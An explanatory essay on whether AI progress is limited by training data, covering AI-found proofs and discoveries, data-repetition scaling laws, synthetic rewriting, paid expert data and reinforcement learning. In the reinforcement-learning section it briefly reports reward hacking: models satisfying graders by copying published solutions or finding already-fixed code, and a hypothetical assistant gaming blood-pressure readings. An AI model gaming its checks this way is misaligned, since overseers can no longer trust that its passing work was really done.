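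Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. That corrects Weil's claim, but it undervalues the search. Bloom probably knew the list better than anyone, yet he had missed all ten solutions. The problems and their solutions were both public, and the model matched them, which makes this a modest example of Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge. It was easier than Swanson's case, though, because each solution was complete in itself and mathematicians had already done the difficult work of finding it.

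### New proofs under a fixed budget

A stricter test has to use problems with no known solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a test, made up of 68 of the 652 problems still open on Bloom's site. Bloom chose ones he considered both important and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write their answers in Lean, a formal language for proofs. They had no internet access, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), they could use an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

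GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Bloom knew of no solution to either, though he had also been unaware of the ten papers in 2025. An overlooked proof seems less likely this time, because the problems are prominent and many people have since used AI to search for solutions.

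The same model could do better than 3% with more money and more attempts. In a less systematic set of runs with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the problems at least once. It solved two of those five in only one of three attempts, so a test with a single attempt would usually have missed them. A few failures therefore don't prove that the model can't solve a problem, since with a one-in-three chance of success each time, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. All these attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

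Within two months, by October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI lists solutions found by any method and at any cost, so 17 out of 68 can't be compared with the score of 3%. Still, these solutions make Patel's question look out of date in mathematics, where models are now producing a fair number of new results.

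A model might find a new proof without combining distant ideas, through a long calculation or a clever search for a counterexample. But an OpenAI model clearly built on existing theory in an earlier result, when it resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages because it could cite a deep theorem that was already proved. A later version in Lean needed 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library did not yet include that theorem.

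### An enzyme system and a dispute over who found it

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported that Claude had made a discovery in biology with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, and it includes a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats.

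*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how Anthropic told about 950 Claude agents to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in about 21 hours, using some 210 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 per enzyme. They narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each.

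One agent noticed a row of repeats near the gene for an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It recognised the similarity to CRISPR, counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for an earlier description. Biologists already knew about the enzyme, but Anthropic claims that the enzyme's arrangement with the repeats and a neighbouring gene is new. The neighbouring gene's protein has no known function.

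Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNA molecules. The system's function is still unknown, and other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* quotes the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang, who called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

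The search avoided several of the obstacles that might explain the lack of discoveries. Anthropic had asked the agents to look for something unusual, and people were ready to test what they found. The agent had the DNA sequence in its input and needed to supply only the comparison with CRISPR, one of the best-known subjects in biology, which is much easier than connecting two obscure facts from memory.

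Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that Claude had made the discovery on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

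Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre says his group analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found on their own, so both could have reached the same result independently. The similarity alone is therefore weak evidence that Claude learned the result from his drafts. An outside check of the training data for text from those drafts would be much stronger evidence either way.

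If Mestre's account of his work is correct, he knew about much of the system before Claude found it, even if Claude never had access to his drafts. The agent's literature search could not have revealed this, because his group had not published the work.

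## Getting more learning from the same text

A developer who has run out of new text can train a larger model on the same text, train on it more times, or use an existing model to rewrite it in different forms. All of these can reduce a model's errors, but the largest published gains come from small models or from comparisons with poorly filtered text.

### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

The penalty for poor predictions falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to many training runs in 2022:

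$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $L$ is the average penalty per token on text the model has not seen, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs. One of them, $E$, is the penalty a perfect model would still have, since nobody can be sure how a sentence beginning "My favourite colour is" will end.

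Extra text brings smaller and smaller gains. If $\beta$ is 0.3, for example, ten times as much text halves the second term, and a hundred times as much reduces it to a quarter. In this formula a larger model cannot make up for a lack of text, because the second term doesn't depend on $N$.

Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so for a fixed budget, doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are roughly equal. If they are exactly equal, the penalty is lowest when the first two terms are the same size, which gives

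$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The right-hand side contains only constants, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for every compute budget. In practice it is about 20.

Before 2022, developers used far less text. They followed an earlier rule under which ten times as much computing meant 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Following it, MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters but only 270 billion training tokens, or about half a token per parameter. Under the newer rule, it would have needed 11 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed Gopher, which has 280 billion, on a similar computing budget because it trained on four times as much text.

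### Why developers exceed it

Developers exceed the rule because smaller models are cheaper to run. Following the rule with Llama 3's training budget would have meant training a model with about 230 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and generating each token would have taken more than three times as much computing.

The loss in quality is small. With both exponents at 0.3, choosing the smaller model raises the first term by 43% and lowers the second by 30%, and their sum rises by only about 6%. A company with millions of users would probably accept this.

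It is harder to say whether recent models exceed the rule, because many are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, so it trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter but only about 15 per parameter overall. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for a Korean model that imply ratios of about 250 and 12.

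A.X K2 also trained on less text than the model it replaced, about 8.5 trillion tokens compared with 10 trillion, and did much better. Its developers give much of the credit to better data processing. A token count is therefore a poor measure of what a model can learn from its training text, even when none of the text is repeated.

### How much repeated text is worth

To measure the value of repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They replaced the number of tokens in the formula with an effective number:

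$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of different tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. The estimated value of $R^{*}$ is about 15. At that value, the first repeat is worth 97% as much as fresh text, and each later repeat is worth about 94% as much as the one before.

For four epochs, $R$ is 3 and the formula gives $1 + 15(1 - e^{-0.2}) \approx 3.7$ times the original text. For 40 epochs, $R$ is 39 and it gives $1 + 15(1 - e^{-2.6}) \approx 14.9$.

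| Epochs | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16.0 |

The evidence for the top half of the table is good. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its penalty on new text was 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Repeating text for up to about four epochs didn't significantly change scores on language tasks.

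The lower rows are less reliable because in this formula more repetition never makes a model worse, while in the experiments it sometimes did. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for 44 epochs, the penalty on new text began to rise partway through. This is called overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text at the expense of patterns that would help with other text. The 14.9 for 40 epochs is therefore best read as an upper limit.

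Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added an overfitting penalty to the formula. They found that larger models overfit faster, and that past a certain point a developer should use extra computing power to train a larger model instead of training for more epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters.

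Repetition can still help a lot where text is very scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtered web text in languages such as Basque or Slovenian may total only about 100 million tokens. With that much English text, they more than halved the penalty by using many more parameters and epochs than the standard rule recommends. This took thousands of times more computing, which is practical only because the starting point was so small.

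Developers can repeat some sources more than others. GPT-3 was trained on 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but less than one full pass over its Common Crawl text. Developers also have to weigh repeating good text against using worse text. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one pass over unfiltered web text gave better results than 32 passes over strictly filtered text, and they suggest that a compromise would beat both. They also cite Fang and colleagues, who found that ten passes over a strictly filtered set could beat one pass over a set ten times larger.

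### Reducing memorisation

Developers can make repeated text more useful through regularisation, which makes it harder for the model to memorise the text. One method, weight decay, moves every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps pushing it away from zero. Another, dropout, switches off random parts of the model during training so that it can't rely too much on any one part.

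Lovelace and colleagues report that strong weight decay reduced overfitting by about 70%. Jha and colleagues report that it made models slightly worse when they saw all the text only once, so it suits developers who are short of text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a form of random masking borrowed from diffusion language models and estimated that it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research in which diffusion models gained substantially more from each unique token than ordinary models did.

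Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) achieved a much larger gain in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They asked how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. They combined repetition and regularisation with ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions.

Averaging helps because the models make different mistakes. Suppose one model gives the correct next word a probability of 90% and another gives it 30%. Their penalties are 0.11 and 1.20, an average of 0.65. Averaging their probabilities first gives the correct word 60% and a lower penalty of 0.51.

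Kim and colleagues estimated that the full combination could match their baseline with 5.17 times less text. They also trained a single model to imitate an ensemble eight times its size. The single model kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling, so users would not have to pay to run several models.

Kim and colleagues estimated the 5.17 figure, which is for the best possible result, by extending a curve beyond the models they trained. The estimate is for training on 200 million tokens, or about 1,700 average books. They predict that the gain would persist with more text, but a leading model trains on about 100,000 times as much. Even if a fivefold gain held at that scale, it would equal a little under two years of growth in training sets at their recent rate.

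### Sparse models and repetition

Most of the evidence that repeating text for four epochs is nearly as good as using fresh text comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Leading open models are now often sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes one that uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, or less than 4%.

In a sparse model, many layers contain small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. Jha and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with the same number of active parameters and the same total amount of training. Repeating the training text up to eight times did little harm to the smallest dense models, but four repetitions began to harm the sparse ones. The sparse models still performed better than the dense ones with up to 16 repetitions, but worse with 32.

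The damage from repetition depended mainly on a model's total number of parameters. For example, repetition harmed a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as it harmed sparse models with 158 million and 244 million in total, even though the sparse models used only 80 million at a time. The researchers found much the same pattern for web pages, academic papers, code and encyclopedia articles.

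One possible reason is that each expert is trained on only part of the text. If the router picks 4 of 64 experts for each token, an average expert receives a sixteenth of the tokens. The router's choices also settle early, so each expert receives mostly the same tokens on every pass. But dropout greatly reduced overfitting without making those choices change more often, so Jha and colleagues think the main problem is what the experts learn. With strong methods for reducing overfitting, sparse models beat dense ones even after 64 repetitions, though no method fully made up for the lack of fresh text.

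The largest model in these experiments had 8.5 billion parameters, so they don't show how a model with 2.8 trillion would respond to repeated text. Still, the estimate of the usable stock of web text treats repetition as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. For large sparse models, the lower end of that range seems safer.

### Rewriting web text

Developers can have a language model restate a page instead of repeating it word for word in the training data. If a page contains the line "Well 7, 212 ft, sandstone", one version could put this into a full sentence, and another could ask how deep well 7 is and give the answer. Training on several forms of the same fact makes it easier for a model to learn and use.

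In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare different kinds of generated text. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages, either in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers, and write new textbook chapters based on keywords from the web.

With larger amounts of training text, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same penalty five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook chapters alone was clearly worse. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. Kang and colleagues couldn't fully explain why mixtures work best. The generated text used a slightly narrower range of words, so the web pages may supply variety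 that rewriting removes.

A fivefold or tenfold gain in speed can come from only a modest improvement in the text, because the penalty falls so slowly as text increases that matching the improvement can take many more tokens. The web text in this study was also unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from tidying up pages that a good filter would have removed. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and rewritten text seemed to help larger models less.

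DatologyAI, a company that sells data preparation, reports a similar gain in *BeyondWeb* (2025). With the company's rewritten text, a model with 8 billion parameters needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the test scores it reached with 180 billion tokens of web text, about 7.7 times fewer. But that web text had also had little filtering. To match 180 billion tokens of a mixture that included Nvidia's rewritten text, the model needed 66.2 billion, or 2.7 times fewer. This smaller reduction is a better guide to what a developer who already prepares text carefully might gain.

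A smaller experiment by DatologyAI measures the effect of rewriting more directly. A model trained twice on 10 billion tokens of good web text averaged 45.5% across 14 tests. A model trained once on the same text and once on a rewritten version of it averaged 49.2%. Training on 20 billion tokens of different web text gave 46.2%. The rewritten version was more useful than the same amount of new web text, at least for a small model on these tests.

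The Kimi Team tested whether rewriting training text helps a model remember facts. They gave an early version of Kimi K2 extra training on encyclopedia text and then asked it the short factual questions in SimpleQA.

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text, repeated for 10 epochs | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version, repeated for 10 epochs | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions, one epoch each | 28.94% |

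Rewriting the text once produced 70% of the total gain, which may be why the team used at most two rewritten versions of each of its other large collections. *Kimi K2* gives only these three scores and no measure of how much they would vary if the team repeated the experiment, so the difference between one version and ten is less certain than the benefit of rewriting at all.

Rewriting text takes fairly little compute compared with training on it. A model uses about two operations per parameter to write a token, so a rewriting model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, and perhaps twice that if it also has to read a source of similar length. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on that token takes 420 billion operations. Kang and colleagues found that a rewriting model with 70 billion parameters gave no better results than one with 8 billion.

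Developers now use such text on a large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists five collections of training data totaling about 21.6 terabytes. Web and question-answering text makes up only a quarter of this. Most of the rest is reasoning about mathematics and code, along with rewritten text, planning and games. The sizes don't indicate how often the models were trained on each collection.

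Researchers measured the gains from four epochs, ensembling (fivefold) and rewriting (7.7-fold) separately, with different models and baselines, so it would be a mistake to multiply them and conclude that text could be worth more than 140 times as much. The methods also overlap, since regularisation and rewriting both stop a model from memorising exact wording. Nobody has shown how large the combined gain would be in a model of the largest size.

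### What rewriting cannot add

A rewriting model that has only a page to work from can't know how deep a well is if neither the page nor its own training gave the depth. Information theory has a general version of this, called the data processing inequality. If $W$ stands for the facts about the world, $S$ for the source, $M$ for the rewriting model and $T$ for the rewritten text, then

$$I(W;T) \le I(W;S,M)$$

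The left side is the amount of information the new text carries about the world, and the right side is the amount the source and the rewriting model carry together. The rule holds as long as the rewriting uses no other input that depends on facts about the world, such as a web search or a measurement. The model might guess a fact correctly by luck, but a reader would have no reason to believe it.

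Rewriting can still produce statements that are new to a reader. If a report says a well starts 900 feet above sea level and is 212 feet deep, a rewritten version can add that the bottom is 688 feet above sea level. The report implied this, but a model trained on the report might never have worked it out. A developer could also give the rewriting model two papers at once and train on a text that discusses both. This might help with cases like fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, once someone had chosen which papers to combine.

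The inequality also allows for a rewriting model that adds facts its source lacks. If the report doesn't mention the county, the model may recognise the valley and add the county's name, and a model trained on the new version will learn that fact. In textbook chapters written from keywords, nearly all the facts come from the writing model. Such text could also pass on the content of pages that an older model was trained on before their owners blocked crawlers. The new model would then gain knowledge that another AI system already had.

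Rewriting seems to help even when the rewriting model adds little knowledge of its own. DatologyAI compared summaries written by a model with 8 billion parameters with textbooks and other material written by a larger one. Both kinds of text raised the average score from 45.5% to about 47%, although the summaries relied mainly on their sources. Kang and colleagues' larger rewriting model presumably knew more than the smaller one, yet it didn't help more. In the Active Reading experiment, a small model learned far more from study material it had written itself than from repeating the original articles. It had no better-informed teacher, so the gain must have come from the articles and the way it studied them.

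Other results are harder to interpret. When DatologyAI had a Llama model write continuations of web passages, training on the passages and continuations worked as well as training on twice as much real text. The company points out that Llama had been trained on far more than those passages and may have added knowledge from that training. Average test scores can't show whether it did. A better experiment would remove certain facts from the source text and have two models rewrite it, only one of which had been trained on those facts. Researchers would then train a new model on each rewrite and test both on the missing facts.

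A rewriting model can also introduce errors by changing facts that conflict with what it has already learned. If it treats a depth of 212 feet as unlikely for the area and changes it to 112, every version it writes may contain the wrong number, and a model trained on ten versions would encounter the same error ten times. The Kimi Team checks each rewritten passage against the meaning of its source, but still lists factual accuracy as an unsolved problem for rewriting on a larger scale. Keeping the original page in the training text means the correct depth appears at least once.

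## Learning from sources other than existing text, and what this does to capability growth

Facts that rewriting can't supply have to come from other sources, such as a person who knows the subject, a company's files, a camera, or a test of whether an attempt worked. AI developers already use all of these, but they disagree about whether such sources can keep models improving once public text runs short.

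### Paying experts to write and grade

AI companies have long paid crowd workers to grade chatbots' answers, and IEEE Spectrum credits this grading with making models more useful and responsive. The companies now also hire lawyers, doctors and scientists to judge specialist answers and to write problems and their solutions.

One of the largest suppliers is Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that claims more than five million experts in its network. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that professional work depends on two kinds of knowledge that models don't automatically have: how people do a task, and how a particular company does it, given its own systems and standards. Foody sells this knowledge, so he has an interest in calling it essential. But his description fits what Collins found among the laser builders, who lacked many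 details simply because nobody had a reason, such as payment, to write them down.

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a report by The Information relayed in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% came from AI model developers, and about two thirds went to the experts. Outlook Business's *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day.

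Figures for the whole industry are much less certain. *Feeding the machine* gives a rough estimate from investors and insiders of over $10 billion a year, most of it from about five companies. That is plausible given Mercor's revenue and that of its rival Scale AI, which SemiAnalysis reports as $1.4 billion in 2024, but no good statistics exist to confirm it.

This spending buys little text compared with what pretraining uses. If Mercor's experts earn $100 an hour and write 500 words an hour, $4 million a day pays for 40,000 hours of work and 20 million words, which adds up to about 9 billion tokens a year. Llama 3's training set was more than 1,600 times as large. Expert writing therefore can't replace the web in pretraining, but it is useful in the later stages of training, which need far less text, because a developer can order exactly the material a model lacks.

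Quality is hard to maintain as the work grows. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that finding experts is easier than managing them. One researcher asked how a company can make sure contractors aren't just using language models. If they are, the developer is paying for text that a model could already produce.

### Company files and users' conversations

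A company's records often show how people did a piece of work, including the drafts they rejected and the objections colleagues raised. Little of this is public. Some AI developers get access to similar knowledge through partnerships with software companies. Barber and Denain give the example of Anthropic working with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Others build imitations of business software. Deeptune, a start-up that Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which models can practise. These imitations can teach a model how to use the software, but they don't contain a real company's past decisions.

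Companies that run AI products also have their users' conversations to learn from. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models produced 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Most of the new information is in the users' replies. A user who reports that a suggested repair didn't work has tested the model's answer at no cost to the developer. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn its users' data into training tasks.

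Nobody knows how much useful material companies hold, and they have good reasons to guard it. Meta indefinitely suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach at Mercor in March 2026, though Mercor said the effect on customer and contractor data was very limited. A hospital or law firm with confidential files would probably be even more cautious.

### Images and video

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images are worth 300 trillion tokens of text and its videos 1,350 trillion. Both figures depend on how much text one picture is worth. A study they cite puts the minimum at about 3 tokens, while programs that process images often use hundreds. They settle on about 30, the geometric mean. A trillion photographs a year for ten years would then come to

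$$10^{12} \times 10 \times 30 = 300 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

For video, they start from the 500 hours that people upload to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. They treat each second as one image, assume ten years of uploads, and divide by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic. At 30 tokens a second, this gives about 4,000 trillion tokens, three times their published figure. The published figure matches 10 tokens a second, so they may have used a different value from the one they describe. The number of tokens to count per image is a much larger uncertainty. At 3 tokens a second the total would be about 400 trillion, and at 300 about 40,000 trillion.

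Villalobos and colleagues conclude that images and video would not much change their forecast of a text shortage. The totals also overstate what developers can use. The first total counts photographs taken, most of which presumably stay on people's phones. Many videos show someone talking, so they add little beyond a transcript.

A thousand hours of video showing skilled work could be more useful than another trillion tokens of web pages for a model that has to guide a person's hands or control a robot. It is less clear how much video helps with text tasks. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study that found some benefit from training on text combined with another kind of data. They also point to much larger stores, including DNA data. A 2015 forecast put its growth at 2 to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. Training on DNA might well make a model better at biology, but there is no obvious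 reason it would help with law.

### Learning from tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from the results of its own attempts. As Barber and Denain explain, each task has an instruction and a grader, which is usually a program. The model works in an environment, such as a folder of code or a copy of a spreadsheet application. If the instruction is to fix a bug, the grader can run the tests that the faulty program failed.

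The model makes several attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. A common method compares each attempt's score $r_i$ with the average score $\bar{r}$ for the same task. In its simplest form, the adjustment is proportional to

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The average is 0.25, so $A_i$ is 0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. The training program then makes the choices in the passing attempts slightly more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

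A model can gain an ability this way that no page describes. For example, if the successful attempts began by reproducing the fault and the failed ones by editing the code, then after thousands of tasks the model will usually reproduce the fault first, even if no programmer ever recommended it. The limit on rewriting doesn't apply here, because running the program supplies information that was in neither the text nor the model.

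Each attempt supplies very little information, however. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, and only about 0.14 bits on average if the model passes 2% of the time. The attempt may have taken thousands of tokens, while in pretraining every token provides a correction. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor way to learn a large number of separate facts, such as the depths of a million wells, and is much better suited to learning methods that work on many tasks.

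The model also has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. If it has a 2% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If its chance is one in 10,000, that falls to 0.6%. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Tasks the model never passes at first may become learnable after it has practised on easier ones, so developers look for tasks with a wide range of difficulty.

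A typical task costs between $200 and $2,000, and a copy of a website for the model to practise on costs from about $20,000 to $300,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it went on the environments themselves, such as website copies. One estimate puts computing at about $2,400 per task, which is more than the task itself costs, so a bad task wastes more than its price. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

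A model may also learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may look up a published solution or find a later version of the program in which someone has already fixed the bug. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered protection against reward hacking the most important quality of a task. Models had become less prone to it over the previous year, but making a reliable grader still took many rounds of correction.

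### Whether the skills are new

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new skills or makes them use existing ones more reliably. One way to test this is to give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the original models. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given a large number of attempts. The training seemed to have made the models favor solutions they could already find and lose some less common ones.

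Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the difference in training may explain them.

The distinction is also partly a matter of degree. Suppose a proof needs five steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the proof once in 100,000 attempts on average. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the proof 59% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but a user would have had almost no chance of seeing the whole proof.

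A model's pretraining text still affects how much it gains from reinforcement learning. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) describes an experiment by Akter and colleagues in which a fifth of one model's pretraining text was worked reasoning. After reinforcement learning, that model scored 32.4% on a programming test, compared with 13.2% for a model pretrained without such text. Tramel also cites a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning amplifies patterns from pretraining. Tramel concludes that pretraining limits what a model can achieve through reinforcement learning.

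AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. But it could play millions of games with fixed rules and a definite result. A language model that has to advise a company or design a drug has no such game to practice on, so it depends much more on what people have written.

### Learning from the world

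David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that models are approaching the limit of what they can learn from human data in mathematics, programming and science. Their reason is that this data can't include discoveries nobody has made. They expect future systems to learn mostly from their own experience. Such a system would act over months or years, observe what happens, and be rewarded for measurable results instead of a person's opinion of its answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from whether its advice improved someone's sleep.

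Villalobos and colleagues similarly think that models will probably need to learn from the real world to surpass human knowledge of it. In principle, this can recover knowledge that nobody recorded. For example, a system that drilled enough wells with a microphone attached could learn what the engineer knew about the sound of the drill.

The main difficulty in learning from real-world results is speed. A laboratory running 100 experiments a day would produce 36,500 results a year, while a computer running ten short program tests a second would produce as many in about an hour. Real experiments also cost more, and some mistakes can't be undone. Many outcomes have several causes, so a person may be sleeping better because of a new mattress rather than the assistant's advice. Measurable results are also as open to reward hacking as program tests are. An assistant rewarded for lower blood pressure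 readings could learn to remind people to take readings only when they are relaxed.

Silver and Sutton argue convincingly that AI systems need experience to gain knowledge nobody has yet. They are less convincing about how soon experience could replace text in fields where results take months. Even when Claude searched quickly for new enzyme systems, people still had to do the laboratory work.

### The argument over a data limit

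At a conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that pretraining in its current form would end because "we have but one internet". In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's work on its Gemini models, said there were "no walls in sight", and called the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.0 as large as any his team had seen. The two statements are compatible, although Tramel quotes them as opposing views, because Sutskever was talking about the supply of training data and Vinyals was talking about the quality of a finished model.

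Villalobos and colleagues hold a position between these. They expect reliance on public human text to become unsustainable around the end of the decade, but think developers will probably overcome the shortage with generated text, other kinds of data and more efficient training. They also report that in 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall progress.

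Test results so far show no slowdown. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems with known answers, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected or removed faulty problems between those dates, so the two scores cover slightly different questions, but these changes can't explain such a large rise.

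This is evidence against the prediction that models would stop improving in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, because developers had not yet reached the limit it describes. By the earlier estimate, Grok 4 used text equal to only about 14% of the usable stock. Developers had nearly used up the most easily collected English text by about 2024, and models kept improving afterwards, which is some evidence about the effect of a smaller shortage.

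The record also doesn't show the effect of data alone, because much else changed too. Computing for the leading models has grown about fivefold each year. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 6. Together these are equivalent to about 12 times more computing each year. Some of the gain in methods comes from using data better, so the effects of methods and data can't be fully separated. Over the same period, developers added reinforcement learning, rewritten text and expert-made problems, and let models reason for longer before answering.

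Separating these effects would require training several large models with the same computing budget and leaving out a different source each time. Such an experiment would be expensive, and nobody has published one at the scale of the leading models. The available evidence shows at most that the methods together have kept progress going as easily obtained text became scarcer.

### Fields with and without checkable answers

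If reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent progress, models should have improved most where a program can check the answer. The best-documented gains fit this prediction. Programs can check the answers to FrontierMath problems and most programming tasks. People told Barber and Denain that this kind of training began with mathematics and code, and that these subjects still have the most tasks.

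Results elsewhere are less impressive. In June 2026, the hedge fund Bridgewater published a test of the best models on document-analysis tasks that its investors consider trivial. The models scored around 50%, and stayed under 80% even with instructions written by Bridgewater's experts. Bridgewater attributed this limit to judgement that its experts couldn't fully write down. In 2025, public broadcasters found significant problems in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. Access to models also did not clearly help beginners complete laboratory work that year.

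These results come from different models and dates and use different measures, so they can't show how much faster mathematics has advanced. Any such comparison is also difficult because a field without an answer key is hard to measure for the same reason it is hard to train for. Models may have become better at giving legal advice or planning research without any test recording it. The index is affected too, since tests are easiest to include when their answers are easy to score.

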